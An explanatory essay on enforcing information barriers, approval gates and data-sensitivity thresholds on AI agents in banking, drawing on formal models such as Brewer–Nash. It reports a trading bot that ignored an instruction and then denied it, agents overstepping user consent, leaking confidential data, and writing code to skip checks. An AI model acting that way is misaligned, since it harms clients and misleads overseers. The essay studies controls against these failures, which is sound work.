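# Information barriers, approval gates and data-sensitivity thresholds for AI agents

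## What the three controls are and what an agent changes

Firms that hold other people's money and secrets limit what their staff may do with them. An information barrier keeps one department's information from another department with conflicting interests. An approval gate holds an action until the right people agree to it. A sensitivity threshold restricts what may happen after someone handles material above a set level of confidentiality. All three are older than artificial intelligence, and firms designed them for human staff. Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, so the controls have to work on software that chooses its own steps.

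Finance is an early case. Singapore's DBS, OCBC and UOB are redesigning wealth advice, client onboarding and compliance work around agents, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists the kinds of agent those firms are beginning to explore, from software that answers customers to software that places trades. Ruppert warns that multi-step work by agents can be hard to trace afterwards and that agents may unintentionally disclose sensitive data.

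### An agent at work in a bank

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses doing tasks independently on a person's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's definition matters more for compliance. In this sense, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, step after step. A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside system, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment.

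The model runs inside a loop, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sapien*. A control program gives the model the task and the history of earlier tool calls and their results. The model returns either the next tool call or a statement that the task is complete. If the model returns a call, the program runs it, adds the result to the history and repeats the loop.

Suppose an adviser at a bank asks an agent to write the monthly report on a client's share portfolio and email it to the client, with a copy to the desk that places the client's trades. The work might go like this:

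| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the client's records | Holdings and contact details |
| 2 | Fetches market prices for the holdings | Prices; one share has jumped |
| 3 | Searches the bank's documents for an explanation | A memo by the bank's deal advisers about an unannounced takeover bid |
| 4 | Writes the report | A two-page draft |
| 5 | Proposes to email the draft to the client and the trading desk | Nothing yet |

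The agent took step 3 without being told to, because of what step 2 returned. A sensible human assistant might have done the same.

The path is the ordered record of everything the agent has done on the task so far, including the inputs and outputs. When the agent proposes the email, the path holds four steps, of which three are tool calls and one is the model's own writing. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports observing paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands.

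A firm can place a policy engine between the proposal at step 5 and the sending of the email. This is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the firm's rules and then allows, pauses or blocks it. Many agents have checks inside their own code, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write and run programs could write one that sends email directly and skips the check. An outside engine has a similar weakness, since it can stop only the actions that pass through it. Fintech News Singapore describes an industry framework, backed by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, that applies this idea. Under the framework, institutions authorise an agent's action, or send it to a human reviewer, and record the decision before the action takes effect.

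### The three controls in an ordinary firm

The standard example of an information barrier, also called a Chinese wall or ethical wall, comes from banking. ILPA's *Chinese wall*, a glossary entry from a trade body for investors in private funds, describes barriers between a bank's corporate finance side, which advises companies on deals, and its share research and trading operations. An adviser working on a takeover knows that the target's share price will probably rise, and a trader who heard about the deal could buy shares before it was announced. Securities law in many countries backs these walls, though firms also build them to protect clients from one another. In the bank example, the memo is on the deal side of the wall and the trading desk is on the other, so a compliance officer should worry about the copy emailed to the desk.

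An approval gate is a rule that blocks an action until one or more required approvals of that action are on record. Banks already offer such gates for business payments. Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control* lets a business set a limit for each user, above which a second user must approve the payment, or require two or three users to approve every payment. Citi offers its commercial clients a similar arrangement in which a payment goes to a group of checkers chosen in advance, one of whom verifies the request on a separate device and releases the money. A gate on the agent might hold every email to a client until a named adviser has read and approved the draft.

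Sensitivity thresholds start from the sensitivity labels that firms put on their files. A company might label documents public, internal or confidential, let anyone send out a public brochure, and forbid staff to send a confidential contract to an outside address. With an agent, the rule has to cover more than the file itself. Once the agent has opened the contract, it can repeat the contents in an email with no attachment, so the rule restricts what the agent may send from that point on.

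All three controls therefore bear on the same email at step 5, but none prohibits it outright. If the agent had skipped step 3, the copy to the trading desk would not have raised an information-barrier question, and whether the email crossed the data-sensitivity threshold would have depended only on how the bank labels the client's own records.

### Rules about one action

Most controls on software are simpler than this. Examples are "This agent may not send email" and "No payment above 10,000", which depends on the amount as well as the kind of action. Both are single-action rules, meaning that the agent's identity and the proposed action are enough to decide them. They are quick to check and easy to explain to an auditor, and a policy engine needs no memory to apply them. Unlike written instructions to a model, they also enforce the limit. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent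 without access to email cannot send any, whereas telling an agent not to send customer data only makes it less likely to do so.

Tool permissions cause trouble when the same action is right in one case and wrong in another. If a bank forbids its reporting agent to send email, the agent can't deliver its reports, but if the bank allows email, it also allows the email at step 5, whether or not there is a memo. Tiffany and colleagues give a similar example in which a user asks an agent to refund the person who paid them last week. The list of permitted tools must include the one that sends money, which lets the agent send any sum to anyone. Limits on the amount or recipient would help, but nobody knows the right amount or recipient until the agent has read the transaction history.

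A filter that inspects the text of each message does not solve this problem. It can find a social security number in an email, but it cannot detect from the email alone that the agent had already opened a restricted deal file. In the bank example, the report might only advise the client to keep a certain stock, which would be harmless advice from someone who had never seen the memo.

A small change in wording can make a payment rule path-dependent, meaning that whether it allows a given action can depend on what happened earlier. "No payment above 10,000" always forbids an agent from paying 12,000. "No payment above 10,000 without a second signature" forbids the same payment only until the second signature is given.

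Single-action rules are often enough for human staff, because a person's job title indicates what they have probably seen and done. A trader has a login for the trading systems but not for the deal files, so the firm can usually assume that the trader has not read those files. That assumption is much weaker for an agent that several departments use and whose tools and instructions may change from week to week. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, seems to have reconsidered the comparison with staff. In July 2026 it published guidance telling financial institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees". By October it had withdrawn that guidance and was warning banks that agents "do not reason like humans", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

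### What changes when an agent does the work

Conventional office software calls the same systems in the same order each time, so a compliance team can inspect the sequence once and approve it. An agent picks its steps at run time, based on what it has just read, so there is no fixed sequence to approve in advance. The bank could test its reporting agent on a hundred portfolios and never see step 3, if no share price in them had jumped.

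Two runs of the same task can also differ. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and simulated customer service, running each task five times. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order. Order matters little for many purposes, but it can determine whether a barrier is breached, because an agent that reads the memo before sending the report can use the memo in the report. It is not clear that the problem fades as models improve. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways of solving the same task.

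Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found steadier behaviour on 19 short office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Six older models did each task ten times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details the agent filled in at each call scored 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The variation in details did not predict whether the agent succeeded at the task, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That conclusion does not extend to compliance, because the recipient of an email is one of those details, and a report that reaches the client can count as a success even if the wrong desk received a copy.

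What an agent reads early also shapes what it writes later, because it stays in the history that the model works from. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that had to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. While collecting material, it came across a background-check record and passed the sensitive contents on to the manager, who didn't need them. Across 936 tasks of this kind, 12 combinations of model and agent software disclosed protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks on a single run.

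Those figures don't measure everyday leak rates, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only the ones on which another agent had already leaked. In the same study, running each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by roughly 4 to 19 percentage points, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that the next will be clean. The agents also protected information that looks secret far better than other information, leaking on average 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. A filter that searches for card numbers would therefore work best on information the agents already tend to protect.

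A leak doesn't usually show up as a failed task, either. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which an agent worked through 39 sequences of tasks involving personal and office data. There were 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, 67 of them on steps where the agent did what the user asked. In one sequence, the agent had to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, and it revealed to the employee that the company had been secretly investigating them. The agent did schedule the meeting, so a manager who checked only whether the task was done would have found nothing wrong.

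Finally, an agent can delegate work to other agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm with one agent on the advisory side of a barrier and another on the trading side. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The answer may bear on the deal, and the advisory agent holds it alongside the restricted data. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, and someone who inspected only one agent's path could miss the breach. Enforcing a rule that covers both agents therefore requires information about both paths in one place. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leakage in conversations between agents, illustrates the simplest version of the problem, in which one agent reveals information that only it held at the start while the two work on a shared task.

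A firm that wants to keep its barriers, gates and thresholds while agents do the work therefore faces two questions. The first is whether the controls need to track an agent's whole path of actions, or whether well-designed rules that check one action at a time could do the same job with fewer drawbacks. The second is how to manage the drawbacks of tracking the path. The firm must decide which facts to store, how long to keep them and how to share them between agents running at the same time. It must also estimate how many legitimate reports the policy engine will stop because an agent once opened the wrong file.

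## Why a rule about one action cannot do the job

Two runs of the bank's reporting agent show why checking one action at a time is not enough. On Monday the agent reads a public price list, writes a report advising the client to keep a certain share, and proposes to email it to the client with a copy to the trading desk. On Tuesday it reads the restricted takeover memo and then proposes an identical email to the same people. The bank wants to send Monday's email and block Tuesday's.

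A rule that depends only on the agent and the proposed action must return the same verdict on both days, because the agent and the action are the same. Allowing the email lets Tuesday's breach through, while blocking it means the bank loses Monday's legitimate report. Pausing the email for review helps only if the reviewer can find out what the agent read, which is information about the path.

A filter that reads the email gets the same text on both days. Identical wording doesn't rule out a leak, because the agent may have written "keep" on Tuesday after being influenced by the memo, and the barrier exists to prevent advice based on inside information. Approval gates don't raise this question, since only the second signature makes an otherwise identical payment legitimate.

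Failures of this kind also occur in running agents. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on an open-weight model. In 22 of 60 runs, it went beyond what the user had consented to, even though each step passed its own check. A guard that compared each step with the user's request made no measurable difference, while one that checked how the steps combined eliminated the failures. The rate depends heavily on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of failure in a separate offline audit.

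### What a rule can depend on

Kaptein and colleagues write a compliance rule as a function, π(A, P, s*, Σ), that returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the rule. Most rules return only 0 or 1.

A is the agent's identity and whatever the firm has registered about it, such as its purpose, its owner and a digital fingerprint that reveals any change to its definition. P is the path so far. The proposed action, s*, has a type and an input but no output, because it hasn't run yet. Σ is the shared state, a single collection of facts about several agents' paths.

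The rule must always give the same output for the same inputs, so that an auditor can rerun any decision from the log. A language model is awkward to use as the rule because its answers can vary. Kaptein and colleagues would instead record the model's judgement as a step in the path, where a fixed rule can use it.

They apply the function to eight rules:

| Rule | What it checks | A | P | s* | Σ |
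|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | Nobody has altered the agent since registration | ✓ | | | |
| Documentation | Purpose, owner and risk class are on file | ✓ | | | |
| Operating hours | The agent runs only at permitted times | ✓ | | | |
| Personal data | A classification step comes before any access to personal data | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Approval | A high-risk agent has a human approval on its path before it acts externally | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
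| Data exfiltration | How sensitive the data handled so far is, when the agent sends something outside | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Information barrier | An agent that has touched one side does not act on the other | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Step limit | How close the path is to a maximum length | | ✓ | | |

An engine can check the integrity, documentation and operating-hours rules before the task starts, although the operating-hours rule also needs a clock, which the table leaves out. The other five rules need the path. Only the information barrier needs all four inputs. In a related result for human users, Sharifi (2013) proves in *On the Design and Testing of Authorization Systems* that the least restrictive way to enforce a Chinese wall cannot treat each user separately.

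Ordinary access control, which is not one of the eight, can be written as the same function. The function returns 0 if the action's type is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it isn't, regardless of the path, the action's input and the shared state. Some single-action rules also check an amount or a recipient. The two-path argument covers those too, because Monday's and Tuesday's emails are identical.

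Kaptein and colleagues treat access control as a limited case of their policy function. They exclude prompting because a prompt such as "Never send email without approval" influences what the agent proposes but does not take a proposed email and return a verdict.

### Preventing the breach without any history

Access restrictions can sometimes enforce a rule whose violation depends on earlier steps, although Kaptein and colleagues claim they never can. For example, if the bank took email away from the agent, the agent could not email the trading desk after reading the memo.

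A less drastic option is to split the work between two sealed agents, one that can open deal files but can't contact anyone outside the deal team, and another that can email clients and traders but can't open deal files. Neither agent can produce Tuesday's run, and the engine needs only a fixed list of tools, folders and recipients for each. But if the two agents share a folder or can delegate tasks to each other, the memo can still pass between them.

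These designs work because a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that it implies. Schneider makes this point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) and adds that the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs. A rule that forbids everything, for example, enforces every prohibition but also forbids every harmless run.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as any check that decides on an action before it takes effect. In Ray's terms, a firm wants its gate to be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never violate the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a run that complies from start to finish. Stated accurately, Kaptein and colleagues' claim is that no gate that decides without the run's history can be both sound and transparent for a path-dependent rule like the bank's.

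The proof extends the two-path argument. Tuesday's run consists of opening the memo and then sending the email. A sound gate must block at least one of those actions, and a gate without history that blocks an action once will block it every time. But both actions also occur in compliant runs, since an agent may open the memo to brief the deal team or send the email after reading the price list. Whichever action the gate blocks, it stops some legitimate work. A gate that uses the path can allow each action separately and block only the combination.

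Sealing agents blocks much less useful work than banning email does. Monday's report still goes out because the client-side agent can write it. The bank loses tasks that turn out to need both sides, as well as some harmless sequences of actions. For example, an agent that emails the trading desk at nine and first opens a deal file at ten has passed on no deal information, but neither sealed agent can do both. Where deal work and client reporting rarely overlap, these losses may be acceptable, since there is no stored record to lose or corrupt.

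Sealing also keeps a little history, but stores it in the agent's identity. The bank decides which side the agent is on before the task starts and records that in the identity. Similarly, a signed approval attached to a payment puts a record of an earlier event inside the proposed action. In both cases, the fact about the past still has to be stored where the engine can check it.

Tiffany and colleagues compared lists of permitted tools, written afresh for each task, with stateful policies, which also used earlier calls and their results. They assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent and checked whether each policy would still block the attack. On 108 long tasks involving office and software tools, the lists blocked 32.4% of attacks and the stateful policies blocked 64.6%. The gap was narrower on a set of shorter tasks, where the lists blocked 82.7–86.8% and the stateful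 policies blocked 93.2–95.2%, depending on the model.

The lists also tended to do slightly worse at completing the long tasks. The model that wrote them had to either permit a tool like email with any recipient or withhold it for the whole task, and it often withheld it. Tracking the path does not explain all of the stateful policies' advantage, because they also checked the details of individual calls, and the model that wrote them had a second attempt to correct its draft.

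### How much history the engine must store

The engine doesn't need a full record of the agent's actions to decide what to allow, even though any action might matter later. It needs to distinguish two histories only if some later sequence of actions is permissible after one and forbidden after the other.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, define this precisely for AI agents. Their method generates agent runs that satisfy a fixed set of rules, and it reuses what it learns from one history in others that are equivalent for the rules. For a history h, let L(h) be the set of continuations from which the agent can still finish the task validly. A summary φ of the history is safe to use if

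φ(h) = φ(h′) implies L(h) = L(h′).

Two histories may share a summary only if the same options remain valid after both. The smallest safe summary merges every pair of histories that meets this condition.

Shihab and colleagues test the idea on a customer-service task. The agent must issue exactly one refund, and only after it has authenticated the customer, read at least one record and confirmed who owns the item. With at most six actions, there are 5,461 possible sequences for each answer to the ownership question, but the smallest safe summary needs only 21 classes. When they left the ownership answer out of the summary, their method ruled out every valid run. A summary therefore has to include relevant facts the tools returned as well as the agent's calls. For example, the bank agent's document search is the same call whether it returns a newspaper article or the takeover memo.

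*Global Coherence* (2026) sets two conditions. The summary must determine which actions are valid now, and the engine must be able to compute the next summary from the current one and the next action. A payment that needs two signatures shows why the second condition is necessary. The engine must block the payment after no signatures and after one, but if the summary stores only "blocked" in both cases, the engine cannot determine whether one more signature should release the payment.

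*Global Coherence* proves that the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the smallest summary that meets both conditions. The theorem dates from the 1950s and comes from automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines that move between states as they read a sequence. Under the theorem, a machine needs one state for each class of histories with the same valid continuations.

Schneider applied such machines to security and called them security automata. His first example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, is almost the same as the bank's barrier. The machine has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, and sending is possible only from the first. The enforcement software runs the machine alongside the program and gives the machine each step just before the program takes it. The step goes ahead if the machine has a move for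 it; otherwise, the software stops the program.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks rules by how much of the past they need. Single-action rules are at the bottom, and a machine with one state can enforce them. Rules that need the full ordered record are at the top. The Chinese wall lies in between, because it needs the set of earlier accesses but not their order. So does a close relative of the sensitivity threshold, a rule that lowers a program's trust level whenever the program reads untrustworthy data.

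For the bank's agent, three stored facts can cover a simple version of all three controls. The barrier fact has three values: neither side touched, deal side touched, or trading side touched. The approval fact is yes or no. The sensitivity fact is the highest label so far, out of public, internal, confidential and restricted. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible states, few enough to store in five bits. If the bank labels client records confidential and the memo restricted, the summary changes like this:

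| After the agent | Barrier | Approval | Highest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the task | Neither side | No | Public |
| Reads the client's records | Neither side | No | Confidential |
| Fetches market prices | Neither side | No | Confidential |
| Opens the takeover memo | Deal side | No | Restricted |
| Writes the report | Deal side | No | Restricted |

When the agent proposes the email, the engine needs only the last row. The copy to the trading desk breaks the barrier rule, nobody has approved the message, and the restricted label triggers any threshold at or below that level. Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a small set of values like this for each task. Updating it takes the same time however long the path is, and they say it gives exact answers for all eight of their rules.

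The 24 states are an upper limit. If the bank's only threshold is at confidential, public and internal allow the same later actions, and so do confidential and restricted. That reduces the total to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Nobody has to write out the combined machine, either. Schneider points out that separate machines can run side by side, with an action going ahead only if all of them allow it. Ten yes-or-no facts would give 1,024 combined states but take only ten bits to store.

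### When a few stored facts are not enough

A single yes-or-no approval works if the task has one email to approve. If the agent writes many drafts and each needs its own approval, one "yes" would release them all.

Suppose there are n drafts. Reviewers could have approved any subset of them, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Any two subsets differ by at least one draft, which the agent may send in one case but not in the other. The engine therefore needs a different state for every subset, which takes at least n bits. If there is no limit on the number of drafts, no summary of fixed size is enough.

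The growth is manageable in practice because memory grows with the number of drafts awaiting a decision rather than the number of steps, and the engine can delete an entry once the draft has gone out and can't go out again. Ray handles a similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, with a separate counter for each recipient and day that takes up space only once it is in use. Schneider also describes rules that need ever more memory, but he expected real security policies to need only modest amounts.

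Some rules also depend on when earlier events happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has a separate class for rules that limit how far back an earlier event can count. If an approval expires after an hour, for instance, the engine has to store when the approval arrived.

A small summary can also fail when the firm changes a rule in the middle of a task. Suppose the engine has merged the public and internal levels because the threshold is at confidential, and the bank then lowers the threshold to internal. The engine's summary doesn't show whether the agent has already read an internal document. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) proves that, in general, a switch is guaranteed to work only if the old rule already separates every pair of histories that the new rule needs to separate. A firm that expects to revise its rules should therefore store more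 than today's rules require, or keep the full log so that it can rebuild the summary.

Even a gate that sees the full path can't enforce every rule. Schneider proved that software watching a single run can enforce only rules whose violations show up at a definite point in that run. Access rules that depend on history meet this condition, as Basin et al. (2012) note. Ray gives the example of a rule that doesn't meet it, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes the payment, there is no violation to block yet, and once the money has left, the gate can't reverse the payment.

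Checking one action at a time fails for another reason when a rule limits what may influence a message. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two runs with the same free slots, the assistant might offer different times only because one of the busy slots is a confidential interview. Each offer looks fine by itself, and the interview's influence appears only when someone compares the runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor seeing only one run at a time can't detect such a violation without sometimes raising false alarms. They also tested nine language models, which approved the assistant's actions almost every time when judging them one at a time but flagged the problem when given both runs.

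An information barrier has the same difficulty. It is meant to stop deal knowledge from influencing what reaches the traders, but no single path can establish whether that influence occurred. The engine can check a stricter rule, such as "No email to the trading desk after opening a deal file." This path-dependent rule will also stop a report that the agent would have written in exactly the same words without opening the file, so it too produces false blocks, though fewer than a ban on email would.

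## Information barriers: the rule, its legal source and its memory

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires every registered broker or dealer to establish, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, taking into account the nature of its business. Information is material if it is important to the total mix of information investors have, and nonpublic if nobody has released it broadly. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act puts the same duty on investment advisers. US securities law does not, however, order banks to build information barriers.

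Michael, Griswold and colleagues apply this duty to AI tools in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, written for the law firm Skadden in July 2026. They found no reported case on insider trading by or through an AI model. They think the duty to keep reasonable policies may be the more direct risk for firms, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can enforce it even if nobody has traded. The SEC has already brought cases over firms' failure to establish, document or respect these barriers.

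The difference matters for the bank's reporting agent, which read a takeover memo and then proposed to email a client and the trading desk. Insider trading requires a purchase or sale, so a client who keeps a share on the agent's advice has generally not committed insider trading. The bank might still have to explain why software that had opened a deal file could write to clients and traders.

Courts also disagree about what it means to trade "on the basis of" inside information. Michael and colleagues explain that some courts require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only that the trader knowingly possessed it, and that the SEC's own rule is closer to the second view. An agent's path is much better evidence of access than of use, so a rule that blocks certain actions after an agent opens a deal file fits the possession test fairly well. Liability still depends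 on human knowledge and intent, and Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to examine the people who designed, authorised and supervised the model.

The most agent-specific danger they describe is contamination between deals. Agents working on several live deals feed documents into one shared knowledge base, and a model helping one deal team then retrieves or infers confidential information about another deal. They consider written instructions to the model useful but say these may not be enough, citing a news report on a 2023 UK study in which a trading bot ignored an instruction not to trade on certain information and then denied having done so. They also suggest controls such as separating data by deal team or issuer, limiting which models and employees can reach it, requiring approval before a model uses it, and logging the output. Limits on model access matter because an employee on the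 research side who can query the investment bankers' model can bypass the information barrier without opening any files.

The law leaves each firm to decide what records its software must keep of who has read what. The legal standard is reasonableness, which depends partly on what other firms do, and Michael and colleagues say that industry practice for AI is still forming.

### The Brewer and Nash model

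*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives a precise model of information barriers for human staff. It describes a market analyst who must not advise a company while knowing a competitor's secrets. The walls in this model separate clients from one another. The wall between a bank's deal advisers and its traders is the smallest case of the same model, with one conflict and two sides.

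The model sorts information into three levels. An object is a file about a single company. A company dataset contains all the objects about one company. A conflict-of-interest class contains the datasets of companies that compete with one another, such as all the banks. A subject is anyone who asks for access. The system keeps a table, N, with a row for every subject and a column for every object. Each cell starts as false and becomes true when the system grants that subject access to that object.

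Under the read rule, a subject may open an object if it belongs to a company dataset that the subject has already accessed, or to a conflict class in which the subject has accessed nothing. Write x for an object's conflict class and y for its company dataset. The system grants access to object r if, for every object c that the subject has already accessed,

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r.

Under the write rule, a subject may write to an object only if the read rule allows access to it and the subject has read no unsanitised information from any other company's dataset. Sanitised information is material disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it concerns. It has its own dataset and conflict class, so everyone may read it.

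Brewer and Nash prove from these rules that a subject can reach at most one company dataset in each conflict class, and that unsanitised information never leaves the dataset it started in.

Suppose an advisory firm has three clients: Bank A, Bank B and an oil company. The banks compete with each other, and the oil company competes with neither. An agent starts with no history:

| Company files the agent has read | What it may read next | Where it may write |
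|---|---|---|
| None | Any client's files | Any client's files, or the sanitised files |
| Bank A | Bank A, the oil company | Bank A only |
| Bank A and the oil company | Bank A, the oil company | Nowhere |

The agent may open either bank's files first. If it had opened Bank B's first, it would have lost access to Bank A's instead. No fixed list of forbidden files could express this, because neither bank is off limits until the agent reads the other's files. It makes no difference whether the agent reads the oil company's files before or after a bank's.

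The free choice is riskier for an agent than for an analyst, who picks a client deliberately. An agent may open a file because a search returned it, and a search across all three clients could show it extracts from both banks at once. To keep the wall intact, the engine has to apply the read rule to each search result before the agent receives it. This is a finer check than permission to use the search tool.

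### Why the write rule is so severe

The write rule exists to stop leaks through a third company's files. Suppose one agent has read about Bank A and the oil company, and another has read about Bank B and the oil company. Each has obeyed the read rule. If the first agent copies something about Bank A into the oil company's files, the second can read it there and will then know about both banks.

The rule prevents this, but it also severely restricts writing. In the last row of the table, the agent cannot write to either client's files or even to the sanitised files. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, points out that the rule stops anyone who has read two companies' datasets from writing at all, so a consultant with a second client could add nothing to the system. He considers that unacceptable in practice. He also thinks the restriction is misdirected, since a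 consultant who wants to betray a client can telephone a competitor. Firms already have to trust their consultants not to do that.

Sandhu argues that the threat the system can usefully guard against is a program that leaks information while running with an honest consultant's permissions. An agent fits that description closely, because whatever it has read stays in its history and can leak into what it writes, as happened in Guo and colleagues' tests. The assumption behind the write rule is therefore about right for a single run of an agent, but it becomes excessive when carried over from one task to the next for the same agent or user.

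Sandhu's remedy applies the strict rule to each program rather than to the person. A consultant may work for both Bank A and the oil company, but uses a separate session for each. The session for Bank A cannot read the oil company's files, so it can safely write to Bank A's. An agent can work the same way if each client's task starts with an empty history. For work that needs both clients' files, Sandhu allows a session that can read both but write only to files that carry both clients' labels. The firm could keep an internal comparison of the two clients in such a file, but could not send it to either client.

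In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) replaces the ban on writing with additional walls. In the example, the agent could write about Bank A in the oil company's files, and the system would then treat those files as conflicting with Bank B's. This lets agents do more work, but one agent's writing now changes what other agents may read. Brewer and Nash's harsh write rule lets the engine judge each subject from that subject's own row of N.

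Sanitising the information would avoid the problem, but only where there is enough data to hide the source. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitising is possible and report that firms have done it in practice. Average lending margins across twenty banks may reveal nothing about any one of them. A memo about an unannounced takeover is much harder to disguise, because removing the names would still leave the industry, the price and the date.

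### How much the wall has to remember

The full table N has a column for every file, but the engine needs far less. For each conflict class, it has to know only which company the subject has chosen, or that the subject has not chosen yet. A class of m companies therefore has m + 1 possible values, and k such classes together have

(m + 1)^k

possible states. Five classes of four companies give 5⁵ = 3,125. Storing one of these states takes little space, since three bits are enough for the five values in each class and 15 bits for all five classes. With 100,000 files, a row of N would take 100,000 bits.

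Sandhu stores the record as a compact list with one entry per conflict class, left blank if the subject has not entered that class. The number of possible entries for each class is its number of companies plus one for the blank, and multiplying these counts gives the number of states. The two banks and the oil company give (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 states. These states are also enough to apply the write rule, because the list shows whether the subject has read about no companies, one company or several.

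Brewer and Nash also considered doing without the record by assigning each person a fixed set of companies in advance. With three classes of three companies, there are 3³ = 27 sets that contain one company from each class. An administrator gives each analyst one of these sets, and an ordinary list of permissions is then enough. But if an analyst falls ill, a colleague can take over one of the files only if they have never opened a competing company's file. The list can't confirm this, because it shows what the colleague was allowed to open, not what they opened. Sealed agents, each confined to one side of a wall, have the same limitation when a firm wants to reassign them.

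On this basis, Brewer and Nash claimed that the Bell–LaPadula model, the standard military scheme in which people have clearances and documents have classifications, could not represent a Chinese wall correctly. Sandhu showed that it can, provided that each user's label starts blank and rises as the user reads. Because that label records past reading, Sandhu's approach, like Brewer and Nash's, still requires the system to remember which companies a user has read about.

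Both versions make the effects of an access permanent. Once N records an access, nothing in the model reverses it, and Sandhu describes the free choice within a class as gone for good after its first use. This is stricter than insider-trading law requires. Michael and colleagues advise firms to record when they received restricted information, because old information is less likely to be material. After a takeover bid becomes public, most of what the memo contained may no longer be inside information. A firm could then clear the deal flag from its agents' records, but someone would have to check that nothing else in the memo was still secret. A duty of confidence to the client may also continue after the announcement.

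### Whose history counts

The firm has to decide what counts as a "subject" under the rules. For Brewer and Nash, it is the human user. They warn against treating each combination of user and program as a separate subject, because a user could then read about Bank A through one program and Bank B through another.

This mistake is easy to make with agents. If each session is treated as a separate subject, every new session starts with an empty record. That is correct for a model that carries nothing over from earlier work, but the analyst who reads the output remembers earlier sessions. An analyst who asks one session about Bank A and the next about Bank B can combine information that the wall should have kept apart, even though neither session has broken a rule.

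Treating a long-lived agent as the subject causes the opposite problem. If the whole firm uses one research agent, the first employee to ask it about Bank A would block everyone else from asking it about Bank B. That restriction is justified if the agent keeps notes between tasks, because the notes may contain Bank A's secrets, but it gives the firm no protection if the agent's history is cleared after each task.

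Keeping two records seems to work best, as in Sandhu's design. The user's record grows with everything the user's agents have read, and each session has a narrower record that controls where it may write. A user whose record includes Bank A and the oil company can open a session for either client, for both or for neither, but can no longer open one for Bank B. Brewer and Nash would also limit the program, so that access requires the user to have permission to run the program, the program to have permission to open the file, and the user's wall to allow it. An agent with permission to open every client's files would still be unable to open Bank B's on behalf of an analyst who had read about Bank A.

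Some agents run on a schedule with no user waiting for the result. For these agents, the firm has to name a person or team whose record will include what the agent reads. The people who receive the output are the sensible choice, since they will learn what it contains.

When several agents write notes to a shared memory store and later read from it, information can pass between them even if they never communicate directly. Michael and colleagues describe this contamination. Under Sandhu's scheme, a note based on Bank A's files carries Bank A's label, and a note that combines Bank A and Bank B gets a special label that bars everyone from reading it. If a firm gave its whole knowledge base a single label, the base would become unreadable as soon as it held notes on both banks. The firm therefore has to label each note separately, and the engine has to check a note's label whenever an agent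 retrieves it.

### Two agents and one wall

In Kaptein and colleagues' example of the advisory and trading agents, the trading agent's answer breached the information barrier. A question can breach it too. If the advisory agent opens the takeover memo and then asks the trading agent how many of the target's shares the bank holds, the question hints at a deal.

An agent's own path can be enough to detect a breach of an information barrier, so Kaptein and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their rule "cannot be evaluated from A's path alone", where A is the agent. Their rule detects a violation when an agent that has accessed one side of a wall proposes an action involving the other side. If a single agent opens the takeover memo and then asks for the trading desk's order book, the engine can detect the violation from that agent's path, as long as it has a list of which files belong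 to which side. The delegation is detectable in the same way if the bank has permanently registered the trading agent on the trading side, because the engine can then treat the advisory agent's question as a message across the wall and block it.

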